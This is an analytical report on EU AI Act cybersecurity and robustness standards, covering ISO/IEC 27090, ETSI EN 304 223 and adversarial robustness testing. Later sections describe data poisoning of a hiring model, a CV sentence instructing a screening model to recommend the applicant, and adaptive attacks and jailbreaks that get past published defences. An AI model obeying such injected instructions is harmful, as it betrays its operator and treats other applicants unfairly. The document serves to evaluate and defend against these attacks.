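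ISO27001security, an independent site on information security standards, describes the standard's contents on its page *ISO/IEC 27090*. The main clauses cover how ordinary information security applies to AI, how attackers can compromise an AI system, and what mitigations are available, including how these affect one another. Annexes match attacks to life-cycle stages and to the assets at risk, describe AI versions of conventional attacks, and cover federated machine learning, in which several parties train a model without pooling their data.

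The standard covers at least a dozen threats and spends about a page on each, describing the threat, its possible consequences, and how to detect and mitigate it. The threats include data and model poisoning, evasion, membership inference and model theft, so they overlap heavily with the list in Article 15(5). The standard also covers prompt injection, in which an attacker inserts instructions into the text that a model processes. Article 15(5) does not name this attack, but its general wording can cover it.

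ISO27001security has reservations about the approach because the standard concentrates on threats that concern the AI system's owner and largely disregards accidents and insiders. The standard would therefore be of limited help against the stadium steward who uses a valid login to delete a friend's photograph.

WG 5 took some of its vocabulary from 27090. CEN-CENELEC's *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), the enquiry draft of prEN 18282, takes its definition of a data poisoning attack from a draft of 27090, with small changes of wording. That definition covers manipulated training data and poisoned data that a system retrieves while in use. The definitions of attack, confidentiality, integrity and availability come from ISO/IEC 27000, SC 27's general vocabulary, and the definition of inference comes from SC 42's ISO/IEC 22989.

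A note to the definition of poisoning also links it to "data manipulation", as the ENISA study had suggested, but it uses the definition of that term from ISO/IEC 19761, a standard for measuring the functional size of software. That definition covers almost any processing of data, malicious or not, so the note is unlikely to help an engineer find the right safeguards.

The CEN-CENELEC enquiry draft dates from May 2026, so it cites the unfinished version of 27090. WG 5 can now compare the draft's definition with the one in the published standard. The draft has no normative references (other standards that a user must also follow), so a provider could comply with it without reading 27090.

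### ETSI EN 304 223

The ETSI standard builds on a UK government code of practice and on guidelines from the British and American cybersecurity agencies, the NCSC and CISA, according to *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* by the technology trade association techUK. ETSI (2025) announced a first version in April 2025 as a technical specification, TS 104 223. It then put the text through the approval procedure for European standards from September to December, and adopted it on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to publish or endorse it and withdraw any conflicting standards.

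ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) refers to "the voluntary Code" in its definition of end-users but does not otherwise identify it. This is presumably the British code on which the standard is based.

The standard sets out 13 principles across five phases of an AI system's life and divides them into 72 provisions. Forty-nine of the provisions use "shall" and 23 use only "should".

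| Phase | Principles | Provisions with "shall" | Provisions with only "should" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | 1 to 4 | 18 | 8 |
| Development | 5 to 9 | 22 | 9 |
| Deployment | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Maintenance | 11 and 12 | 3 | 5 |
| End of life | 13 | 2 | 0 |

Many of the obligations concern the organisation. Staff must receive AI security training suited to their roles, and developers must keep an inventory of their assets and an audit trail for models, datasets and prompts. Other obligations concern the product more directly. For example, a developer that offers outside customers a programming interface must protect it against attacks, perhaps by limiting how often each customer can query the model, which makes the model harder to copy through repeated queries. Developers must also publish cryptographic hashes, a kind of fingerprint, for the model components they share, so that recipients can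 check that nobody has altered the files.

The standard is least demanding on testing. Only two of the six provisions under its testing principle are obligations. Developers must test everything they release as part of a security assessment, and system operators must test before deployment. The standard only recommends using independent testers. Another provision, under design, requires AI systems to "withstand adversarial AI attacks", but it does not specify which attacks, how strong they may be or how often the system may fail. An assessor could confirm that a stadium camera's developer had run a security test, but the standard gives no basis for deciding whether the camera had passed. ETSI refers readers to a companion document, TS 104 216, for guidance on evaluating systems against the provisions.

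### Why neither document gives a presumption of conformity

SC 27 began work on the international standard ISO/IEC 27090 without a request from the Commission. CEN and CENELEC could adopt it as a European standard, but adoption alone would not make it a harmonised one. Its content would also be an obstacle, because it offers information and advice, and only obligations count for Annex ZA.

EN 304 223 is already a European standard and consists largely of obligations, which makes it look like a better candidate, but ETSI wrote it outside the Commission's AI request, which was addressed to CEN and CENELEC. It has no annex linking its provisions to Article 15, and it mentions the AI Act only as background. The Estonian catalogue entry for EN 304 223 has "None" under directives or regulations, whereas a catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's draft prEN 18282 lists the AI Act and both requests, M/593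 and M/613.

Under M/613, JTC 21 also could not cover a legal requirement just by telling providers to follow either document. Providers can still use both documents as evidence of good practice when explaining their security measures in their technical documentation.

### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

Some high-risk AI systems are also products covered by the European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024). Under Article 12 of that law, complying with the law can count towards compliance with Article 15 of the AI Act.

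According to the text reproduced in *General Provisions*, by the compliance company Prighter, the law deems such a system to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements under three conditions. The product must meet the security requirements in Part I of the law's Annex I, the manufacturer's processes must comply with Part II, on handling vulnerabilities, and the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity must demonstrate the level of protection that Article 15 requires.

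That last condition stops manufacturers from using Article 12 as an easy way around the AI Act. Secure logins and prompt software updates would do little against the printed spectacle frames, so a manufacturer that relied only on those measures would struggle to demonstrate the level of protection Article 15 requires. Article 12 also does not change the requirements on accuracy and robustness. If the stadium camera were a product under both laws, Article 12 could help its manufacturer meet the cybersecurity requirements that apply to the printed frames, but not the robustness requirements that apply to the low sun.

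The 2026 amendments to the AI Act most clearly affect the timing of this link. Article 12 applies from 11 December 2027, according to the law firm Hannes Snellman. The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to start in August 2026, so providers of Annex III systems would have had to meet Article 15 for sixteen months before they could use the link. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, nine days before Article 12 applies. For AI in products covered by Annex I, the link will be available almost eight months before the duties start.

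In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Union also asked authorities to avoid overlaps and inconsistent interpretations when they supervise compliance with different laws. From 3 March to 13 April 2026, the European Commission consulted on draft guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, including its relationship with the AI Act.

Security committees write the standards for the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA). Working group 9 of JTC 13 is responsible for the EN 40000 series, which applies to all kinds of product. In August 2026 ETSI opened the approval process for 17 standards on particular products, such as browsers, password managers and operating systems (Poireault, 2026, *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*).

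The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first standard for the Cyber Resilience Act, EN 40000-1-2, came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 in total are in preparation. It sets out general security principles for a product's whole life, from design to the end of support. It also covers general risk management, according to EVS's catalogue entry for the draft, *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements*. A vocabulary, EN 40000-1-1, accompanies EN 40000-1-2.

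This first standard, EN 40000-1-2, will probably not help a provider use Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act. According to *Current status of standardisation for the Cyber Resilience Act*, an overview by the compliance software company IBF Solutions, there are no plans to cite the standard in the Official Journal. It would therefore give no presumption of conformity that a provider could carry over to the AI Act. IBF Solutions expects Part 1-3, on handling vulnerabilities, to be cited. The standard on technical measures had a deadline of 30 October 2027, six weeks before Article 12 starts to apply.

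The division of labour also leaves a gap in conventional security. WG 5's draft, prEN 18282, covers only AI-specific security and leaves the protection of servers, networks and ordinary software to other standards. For products under the Cyber Resilience Act, JTC 13's standards should eventually fill much of that gap. But a provider that runs a hiring tool entirely as an online service may fall outside that law. It would still need to protect the service against attackers using a stolen administrator password, for which prEN 18282 would provide no guidance.

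### Adopting existing texts or writing a European one

The strongest reasons for adopting an existing text were speed and consistency. ETSI needed about eight months to turn its technical specification into a European standard, while WG 5 took about a year and a half to reach enquiry. A provider that sells worldwide would prefer one set of security rules, and M/613 allows JTC 21 to use international standards that suit the Act's purpose. ETSI's text is also free to download.

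The main argument for a separate text is that the AI Act is meant to protect the fundamental rights of people affected by AI systems, whereas EN 304 223 has system operators choose controls by weighing considerations that include "the cost of implementation in line with their corporate risk tolerance". Suppose an attacker poisons a recruiter's screening model so that it gives lower scores to applicants from one town. The recruiter still fills every vacancy with competent people and loses almost nothing, so it might reasonably decide against an expensive defence, even though the rejected applicants would bear the loss.

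ETSI includes "affected entities" among its stakeholders, though it oddly defines them as individuals and technologies "not directly affected" by AI systems. Only one of the 72 provisions mentions them, and it is a recommendation to support them during and after a security incident.

Article 15 applies to the provider, whereas EN 304 223 divides its obligations among developers, system operators and data custodians. The ETSI standard requires operators to test the system before deployment, but a provider cannot ensure on its own that every customer does so. JTC 21 would have had to rewrite such provisions and add the objectively verifiable criteria that M/613 calls for where applicable. Before using ISO/IEC 27090, it would have had to turn that document's advice into requirements.

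These reasons justify separate requirements but not a separate vocabulary. If "data poisoning" had different meanings in European and international standards, a provider could report two different results from the same test. WG 5 was therefore sensible to write its own requirements and borrow many of its definitions.

Definitions borrowed from security standards can still wrongly frame risk as harm to the organisation rather than to the people an AI system affects. The CEN-CENELEC draft takes its general definition of risk from the AI Act, and its introduction mentions harm to health, safety and fundamental rights. But it defines cybersecurity risk separately, as potential "loss or disruption", and a note based on ISO/IEC 27000 describes threats that exploit an asset's weaknesses and "cause harm to an organization". Under that wording, the recruiter with the poisoned model could record a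 low cybersecurity risk because the people harmed were outside the organisation.

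## What tests of adversarial robustness can measure

Adversarial robustness is a model's resistance to adversarial examples, given a stated set of changes that the attacker may make to an input. Engineers can test random inputs to estimate how often the model fails in ordinary use. They can also attack the model, which gives an upper bound on its robustness, or prove that no change below a certain size alters its answer, which gives a lower bound. These methods suit small changes to images and are much harder to apply to language models.

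### Robustness within a radius

Let f be a classifier, a model that assigns each input to a class, and let x be one input. The classifier is robust at x within radius ε if

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

For a photograph, x is a list of brightness values and f(x) is the class that the model assigns, such as "stop sign". The attacker adds δ (delta), a list of the same length, to x. The double bars denote the size of δ, and ε (epsilon) is the largest size allowed. The condition must hold for every allowed change, so the model is not robust at x if even one change among billions succeeds.

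The definition requires a model's answers to be stable, but they don't have to be correct, so a model that labels every photograph "cat" satisfies it. Researchers therefore usually report both clean accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly without an attack, and robust accuracy, the share it classifies correctly under attack.

Results depend heavily on how the tester measures the size of a change to the input. The ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") measure is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 measure is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Image brightness usually has levels from 0 to 255, which researchers rescale to between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 therefore lets the attacker change every value by up to eight levels.

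CIFAR-10, a common test set of small photographs in ten classes, has 3,072 values per image. Changing every value by eight levels gives an ℓ2 size of about 1.74, which exceeds an ℓ2 limit of 0.5. An attacker could stay within that ℓ2 limit by changing a single value by 127 levels, but this would exceed an ℓ∞ limit of eight levels. A model can therefore do well under one limit and badly under the other.

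The printed spectacle frames from the stadium example exceed both limits because they change a small part of the picture a lot. A face recognition model could be robust within either radius and still fail to recognise the visitor. An assessor testing for the frames would need a different set of permitted changes, such as any pattern that fits on a pair of glasses.

The attacker's knowledge affects the test result but not the model's true robustness, which is defined over every permitted change, whether or not anyone could find it. A tester who has the model's internal parameters can calculate which changes are likely to cause an error, while one who sees only the model's answers has to guess and may give up too soon. A finding that no attack succeeded therefore means little unless the tester also reports what access the attackers had and how many attempts they made.

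### Random sampling

Suppose an assessor draws 300 images at random from a camera's normal footage, and the system gets all of them right. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of no failures in 300 independent tests is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when p is about 1 per cent. The assessor can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the failure rate is no higher than about 1 per cent. Lowering that bound to 0.1 per cent would take about 3,000 tests without a failure.

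This is useful evidence about low sun and dirty lenses, provided the 300 images resemble what the camera will see in use, but not about someone who chooses the input. In the stadium example, where one combination of light and eyewear in a thousand defeats the camera, 300 random tests have a 74 per cent chance of missing it. The bound would still be correct, since 0.1 per cent is below 1 per cent, but the banned visitor could still use that combination to get past the camera.

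*RobustBench*, a public benchmark of adversarial robustness by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, shows how much a model's accuracy can differ between the two kinds of failure. Its undefended CIFAR-10 model classifies 94.78 per cent of clean images correctly, and 73.46 per cent of images with common corruptions such as fog. The model classifies no images correctly when an attacker may change each pixel value by up to eight levels.

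### Attack-based testing

In an attack-based test, the tester searches for a permitted change to each image that makes the model fail. Finding one is strong evidence, because anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on the altered image. An unsuccessful search is weaker evidence, because it may have missed a change that would work. The share of images for which the search finds no such change is therefore an upper limit on robust accuracy, and better attacks can only lower it.

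Croce and colleagues' software guide includes a small demonstration in which a defended model classified 46 of 50 images correctly before any attack. It classified 29 correctly after a simple attack and 26 after two stronger ones. The model and the permitted changes to the images were the same throughout.

The choice of attack can change a system's score by a few percentage points, which can decide whether it passes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compares two tests on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a test set with 1,000 classes. One test uses a single common attack, and the other uses AutoAttack, a standard package of four. Eleven defended models scored between 2.3 and 6.0 percentage points lower under AutoAttack. One model dropped from 48.4 to 42.4 per cent and another from 46.0 to 43.1, which reversed their ranking. With a pass mark of 45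 per cent, both would have passed the first test and failed the second.

Attacks can also make a model look less robust than it is if they change the input by more than the test allows. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues reported near-zero robustness for a defence that combines views of an image at several resolutions. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) traces that result to changes up to 20 times larger than the limit of 8/255. Attacks within the limit reduced the defence's robustness but left it "non-trivial". Testers can easily catch this kind of mistake by recording the largest change made, as the RobustBench software does.

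The same paper reports that many of the changes that fooled the defence while staying within the limit of 8/255 also led human observers to similar wrong answers, a problem that is harder to fix. The limit is meant to allow only changes that preserve a picture's meaning. If some permitted changes alter that meaning, the model's "error" may be a reasonable reading of the new image.

### RobustBench scores and their cost in clean accuracy

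RobustBench ranks models by the lowest known measurement of their robust accuracy. It starts with AutoAttack and accepts results from other attacks. The table gives its spring 2026 scores for the top model in each category. The last two columns cover the MeanSparse models, which add a processing step to networks that already have a defence. These models' AutoAttack scores come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

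| Images and permitted change | Top model, clean accuracy | Top model, robust accuracy | MeanSparse, AutoAttack only | MeanSparse, RobustBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 87.28% | 84.33% |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 62.12% | 58.92% |

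A MeanSparse model would lead every RobustBench category if the ranking used AutoAttack alone, but it leads none in the actual ranking. According to the leaderboard, the lower score in the first row is due to attacks adapted to the defence.

Robustness has improved. A 2018 method on the first of these leaderboards scores 44.04 per cent, some 30 points below the current leader. But the leader still fails on about a quarter of images when an attacker may make changes that most people would barely notice. The newest models on the list date from 2024.

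Defences also reduce accuracy on ordinary images. Most models on RobustBench use adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Bunzel compared 186 robust models with undefended ones. The fairest comparison is on ImageNet, where all 30 robust models could be matched with a published accuracy figure for an undefended model of the same architecture. The robust models were on average 8.5 points less accurate on ordinary images. The exact gap is uncertain because the undefended figures come from different papers with different training methods, but only one of the 30 robust models beat its undefended counterpart, by 0.39 points.

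A defence against deliberate changes can weaken a model against accidental ones. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog. The undefended model classified 74.4 per cent correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0 and 38.8 per cent correctly. Adversarial training helps on average across all the corruptions in that test set, but a stadium operator in a foggy city would want to see separate results for each corruption, as would anyone trying to keep the robustness and cybersecurity standards consistent.

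### Retests of published defences

Researchers often publish defences that score well against standard attacks, and others then break them with adaptive attacks, which are designed for a particular defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) summarises the early history. Carlini and Wagner showed that adaptive attackers could evade ten proposed methods for detecting adversarial examples. In a later retest, attacks at least partly defeated seven of the nine defences accepted at a leading machine learning conference in 2018. Those seven had made the model's errors harder to find but had not removed them. In another retest, attacks broke all thirteen of the defences tested, which dated from 2018 to 2020.

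Recent work has found the same weakness in newer defences, including a family that adds "dummy" classes to the model to absorb attacks. A standard attack stops once it has pushed an image into a dummy class, which does the defender no harm, so the test doesn't show whether the attack could have caused a harmful error. *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)* (2026) concludes that AutoAttack and similar tests severely overestimate the robustness of these models, and presents an attack that takes the dummy classes into account.

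The problem also affects privacy, which Article 15(5) covers under confidentiality attacks. In a model inversion attack, someone uses a model to reconstruct what its training data looked like, for example a person's face. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) found that developers had kept testing their defences with fixed attacks and settings, so some of the privacy those defences appeared to provide was due to inadequate tests.

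With adapted attacks, measures of a model's adversarial robustness predicted its exposure to inversion fairly well, even for defences not used to fit the prediction (a pseudo-R² of 0.74, where 1 would be perfect). More robust models tended to be more exposed, so a provider that hardens a model against adversarial examples may make its training data easier to reconstruct, at least in high-resolution image classification. An assessor who tests only for adversarial examples would record an improvement and miss the added exposure.

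Adaptive attacks are thus the better test, but they are harder to turn into a procedure. Croce and colleagues describe them as very time-consuming and "not standardized by definition", which affects whether they suit a legal standard. As a compromise, they restrict which defences may enter the benchmark. A model must not rely on randomness or run an optimisation process while it classifies, and its output must respond to small input changes in a way that standard attacks can use.

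AutoAttack works fairly well as a standard test. For 94 of the 98 defended models on the main CIFAR-10 leaderboard, the lowest known score is within half a point of the AutoAttack score. For the other four, further attacks lowered the score by 2 to 11 points. The agreement may partly overstate AutoAttack's reliability, because researchers may not have tried very hard to break some of the 94. Regulators also have less freedom than benchmark maintainers to turn away systems that are awkward to test.

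### Proofs and randomised smoothing

A mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter a model's answer on a given image holds however strong the attack, so proofs give a lower limit on robustness. Attacks give an upper limit. One entry on the RobustBench leaderboard has both. Its developers proved a robust accuracy of 32.24 per cent, and attacks reduced its score to 32.64 per cent, so the true figure lies within that 0.4-point range. The defence lowers accuracy on unaltered images to 44.73 per cent, compared with 94.78 per cent for an undefended model on the same task.

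In its standard on formal methods, ISO/IEC (2023) lists three possible results: a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive answer. It warns that these methods can be hard to apply to large models, and it distinguishes local properties, which concern one input, from global ones, which hold for all inputs. A local proof might show that a photograph of a car keeps its label when rotated by up to five degrees, but it would not cover other photographs. Global properties are harder to state for images, because no simple rule on pixel values defines all pictures of cars.

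Randomised smoothing, a method from 2019 that works with larger models, combines a proof with sampling. The system makes many copies of the input and adds random noise to each. The noise follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with standard deviation σ. The model then classifies the copies, and the system gives the most common class, A, as its answer. Let pA be the probability that a noisy copy falls into class A, and pB the probability for the runner-up. The answer cannot change within an ℓ2 radius of

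R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, 90 per cent of a normal distribution lies below the point 1.28 standard deviations above its mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

The formula works because the noisy copies form a cloud around the input. If an attacker changes the input by a distance r, the cloud moves by r/σ standard deviations and still overlaps with its old position. Because of this overlap, Φ⁻¹(pA) can fall, and Φ⁻¹(pB) can rise, by at most r/σ. In the example, a change of size 0.3 could reduce class A's share from 90 to about 75 per cent and raise the runner-up's from 10 to about 25 per cent. The two shares could meet at 50 per cent only if the change reached 0.64.

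Nobody knows pA and pB exactly, so the system must estimate them from a sample. If 900 of 1,000 noisy copies fall into class A, the true value of pA is at least about 0.88 with 95 per cent confidence, and the radius shrinks to about 0.6. Sampling generally fails against an attacker who chooses the input, but it is valid here because the attacker does not control the noise, which the system draws at random after the input is chosen.

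A radius of 0.64 is small. Spread evenly over the image, it allows a change of about three brightness levels per colour value in a CIFAR-10 image, and less than half a level in an ImageNet photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, the radii that smoothing can certify are typically too small to cover even changes that people cannot see. The method also takes a lot of computation, because the system has to classify many noisy copies of every input. The guarantee applies only to the whole smoothed system, so it does not cover a model that a provider tests with the noise but ships without it.

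### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

ISO and IEC's subcommittee on AI, SC 42, has been writing a series on the robustness of neural networks that covers much of this subject. Part 1, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) -- Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2021), is a technical report that sorts the assessment methods into statistical, formal and empirical. The empirical methods are field trials, testing after the event and benchmarking. According to the report, the known remedies for adversarial examples work "to a certain degree only". CEN/CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023) is the European version.

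Part 2, on formal methods, became an international standard in August 2023. SC 42 prepared it with JTC 21. It corresponds to the proofs described above, and its main techniques are solvers, abstract interpretation and model checking. The draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), defines a stability criterion that has to hold across a whole domain, "not a specific set of examples", so testing alone cannot meet it. The catalogue entry for the European adoption of this part, CEN/CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2*, lists it as in development, with a review that closed on 10 January 2023.

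Part 3, on statistical methods, is a draft dated 8 December 2025. Voting on it closed on 28 April 2026, and ISO/IEC still listed it as under development in June. ISO/IEC (2025) acknowledges that a statistical approach is "not sound", meaning that it cannot give the guarantees of a proof, but notes that it can search more widely and find counterexamples.

The draft requires users to set a threshold before they test, and a system counts as robust if its failure rate, or its drop in performance, stays below it. This is formally an acceptance criterion, but the user chooses the number and has to justify it from the task and accepted good practice, so one provider could allow a drop of 5 points and another a drop of 30. For two of its other techniques, which estimate robustness from the geometry of the data or the model's outputs, the draft recommends comparing models rather than judging one in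 isolation.

This scheme is poorly suited to attack-based testing. The draft treats adversarial examples as one more kind of disturbance and gives their measurement two sentences at the end. The user measures how often the model errs under "a fixed maximum input perturbation", and the draft suggests some well-known attacks, followed by "etc". It does not specify a minimum strength for the attack, a number of attempts or the attacker's access to the model. For the model whose score fell from 48.4 to 42.4 per cent, both scores would fit that description. The usual confidence bounds also do not apply, because the altered images come from a search rather than a random sample.

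### Language models and prompt injection

The discussion so far assumes that a small change to the input should not change the output. This is true for some language tests. The draft of part 3 suggests swapping neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, or adding random web addresses to social media posts, and checking that the output stays the same. These are sensible robustness tests for a hiring tool that reads untidy CVs.

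Prompt injection is different because no perturbation radius separates the changes a model should ignore from those it should respond to. The difference lies in what the words mean and who has the authority to give instructions. If an applicant adds a sentence to a CV telling the model to recommend them for interview, the change is smaller, counted in words, than adding a previous job, which should affect the result. Adding "not" to a statement about qualifications is a smaller change still, and should affect the result even more. An attacker can also write a whole page of instructions if that works better.

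Proofs have the same difficulty. In part 2, ISO/IEC gives the set of all valid English sentences as an example of an unbounded domain. A developer can limit the length of the text, or prove that swapping certain synonyms leaves an answer unchanged, but neither would cover an instruction that the developer did not anticipate. Models that accept both text and images can still undergo the earlier tests on their image inputs, but those tests don't measure how a model responds to an instruction written in readable text inside an image.

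Evaluations of prompt injection usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets the system to do something specific, such as reveal a file or approve an application. Good evaluations also report how well the system does its normal work, since a system that refuses every request would have an attack success rate of zero. Some of the attacks are written by people rather than generated by software. HackAPrompt collected such attacks through a global competition, and Tensor Trust through an online game.

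As with image models, the result depends on how hard the attackers try. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) retested defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Stronger attacks adapted to the defences got past them. A low attack success rate on a fixed list of known prompts therefore overstates robustness, as an AutoAttack score can when AutoAttack does not suit the defence.

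An attacker's chance of success also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt independently has a 1 per cent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. A provider could describe the same system as 99 per cent secure against one attempt or 37 per cent secure against 100. The second figure is more informative for a hiring tool that lets applicants resubmit their CVs as often as they like, and security falls further if a successful applicant shares the wording with others.

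## The dispute over testable requirements

Testers can find failures in an AI system but can seldom show that none remain. People who work on the AI Act standards disagree about what this means for Article 15. Researchers at the European Commission want requirements that an assessor can verify. Some academics doubt that a single standard covering every kind of high-risk system can be specific enough for that, and legal scholars find the Act's terms unclear. Several drafters favour a procedure in which the provider analyses the threats, runs tests and justifies the pass mark it sets.

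The word "testable" is part of the problem. ETSI's EN 304 223 has no acceptance criterion for deciding whether a system has passed, although the AI Standards Hub, a British information service, describes it as turning security principles into "clear, testable requirements". The argument over Article 15 is mainly about whether standards can supply such a criterion.

### What the Commission's researchers want

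*Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, a 2023 report by the Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), set out principles for meeting the cybersecurity requirement in the proposed AI Act. According to the report, the requirement applies to the AI system as a whole and not directly to the model inside it, so a provider should assess the security risks of the whole system and combine ordinary security practice with measures specific to AI.

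The JRC conceded that methods for securing AI models have limits, but thought a provider could often still comply by reducing the risk elsewhere in the system. At the stadium, for example, a steward could compare each visitor's ticket with an identity card, so that printed spectacle frames alone would not get a banned visitor inside. The JRC also accepted that this would not always work, and that some systems using emerging technologies might be unable to comply without new controls proven to work. If no adequate defence exists, the provider may have to keep the system off the market.

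The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, an October 2024 policy brief presenting personal views and not the Commission's, offered advice to the people writing the standards. It called for precise requirements that providers could verify and warned that a long list of abstract ones would be "highly counterproductive". For cybersecurity, it said standards should require a risk assessment and a mitigation plan, define specific security objectives, and explain how to verify these through testing.

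They also conceded that standards might be unable to prescribe accuracy thresholds or a way of measuring robustness for every system, and that standards could not mandate particular security measures in advance for every system. They expected most security objectives to concern the whole system, because measures against weaknesses in models and datasets may not work perfectly.

The JRC wanted standards to restrict how providers choose their own pass marks, for example by requiring accuracy thresholds to be "demonstrably appropriate". It never asked for one pass mark for all AI. But "appropriate" is the difficult word in the Act, and this wording repeats it in the standard. The brief contains no worked example of a security objective. A stadium's objective might be that a banned visitor with a week to prepare and an ordinary colour printer gets in unnoticed at no more than one match in ten.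 An assessor could test that, although someone would still have to justify the preparation time, the equipment and the permitted success rate.

### Robustness of what, and robustness to what

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed objection to general standards. It starts from a common definition, that a model is robust if small changes in its input cause only small changes in its output. This definition does not specify which changes count as small, which outputs matter or how stable they must be. The answers depend on what the system is for, so a system can be robust in one setting and not in another.

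They divide the problem into two questions. The first, "robustness of what", concerns which aspect of performance should stay stable. A video filter for children should let through as little harmful material as possible, even if it blocks some harmless videos. A shop that wants to catch most shoplifters may accept more false alarms. For the stadium camera, a provider could measure the share of banned visitors it recognises or the share of other visitors it wrongly stops, and the two can move in opposite directions.

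"Robustness to what" concerns which disturbances the system has to withstand. Tamponi and colleagues expect deliberate attacks to be crucial for a self-driving car but not necessarily for an epidemiologist's forecast of how a virus spreads. They say the relevant disturbances depend on the use case, the data and the model. Blur and bad weather affect images, for instance, while typing errors and changes of style affect text. Some model designs are also more sensitive than others. For example, batch normalisation, a common training technique, improves accuracy but makes some models easier to attack.

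Their main illustration compares two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, on kidney cancer, researchers used six kinds of attack, each at three strengths. In the other, on tuberculosis, researchers trained a network on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on X-rays from the United States. Both teams measured how well the network separated positive from negative cases before and after the attacks or the change in X-ray source, but their tests otherwise had little in common.

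The comparison is weaker than it appears because each team chose the question it wanted to study, and an X-ray system for tuberculosis can also be attacked. The kidney cancer network was also exposed to a change of source, because its training and test images came from different collections. Article 15 would require both providers to consider changed conditions as well as attacks, and a general standard can require that of every provider. Context matters more for the type and strength of the disturbances and for how much loss of performance is acceptable.

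On those matters Tamponi and colleagues have a good case. They point out that the Commission itself requested at least a range of options to suit different purposes. They consider it "hardly feasible" for the same requirements to be as general and as specific as the JRC wants. In their view, the standards planned in November 2025 treated neural networks as if they were all alike and largely left out other kinds of AI. In *Three Challenges to Secure AI Systems in the Context of AI Regulations* (2024), Hamon, Junklewitz and colleagues, who had also worked on the JRC's 2023 report, likewise name the diversity and complexity of AI as an obstacle to compliance.

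The drafts were confidential, so critics of the planned standards relied on titles and public descriptions. Confidentiality also limited how the drafters could reply. Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), some of whom help write the standards, worked from JTC 21's documents of January 2026 in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. For the robustness and cybersecurity drafts, they described only the publicly known scope and what the Act itself implies, without citing clauses.

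Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers of standards as a remedy. A general layer would set principles, terms and minimum evidence. Standards for each domain would list the likely disturbances, their causes and possible remedies at each stage of a system's life. The European standards organisations would also maintain a repository of recommended tests and benchmarks. Providers could suggest methods for it and report lessons, including those from regulatory sandboxes, the supervised test environments that the Act provides for.

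*Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) is the nearest thing to a reply from the drafters, and it accepts much of this criticism. Bisconti leads JTC 21's project on the trustworthiness framework, according to a conference biography, *Mr Piercosma Bisconti*. He and Galisai want general standards to define families of tests and leave "hooks" where each sector inserts its own pass marks. A hospital profile could set a minimum detection rate for a triage tool, and a rail profile could use the same tests with quite different limits.

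The two proposals are therefore close, and both depend on someone writing sector standards. Tamponi and colleagues found little evidence that anyone was doing so. The presumption of conformity also covers only a text that the Commission has assessed and cited, so passing a test added to their repository afterwards would give a provider no presumption, even if the test were excellent. Tamponi and colleagues accept that providers' contributions would only be informative.

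### Legal terms and technical terms

In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" for resistance to both accidents and attacks. The Act puts accidents under robustness and attacks under cybersecurity. An engineer who sends an assessor a "robustness" report full of results from simulated attacks may therefore be answering the wrong paragraph of Article 15.

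Nolte and colleagues trace the mismatch to the law's drafting. The EU's expert group on AI included resistance to attacks under "technical robustness" in its 2019 ethics guidelines, and the Commission still grouped it with robustness in a 2020 white paper. The Commission's April 2021 proposal moved resistance to attacks to cybersecurity, but Recital 27 of the final Act kept the older usage. Lawyers still differ over what "robustness" covers. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) refers to this analysis, yet uses "robustness" in Article 15 to mean a system's resistance to people who try to get round its safeguards.

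Another mismatch is with the EU's Cybersecurity Act, whose definition of a cyber threat includes accidents. A certificate under that law can count towards the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, but it is unclear whether the wider definition would then apply to that requirement.

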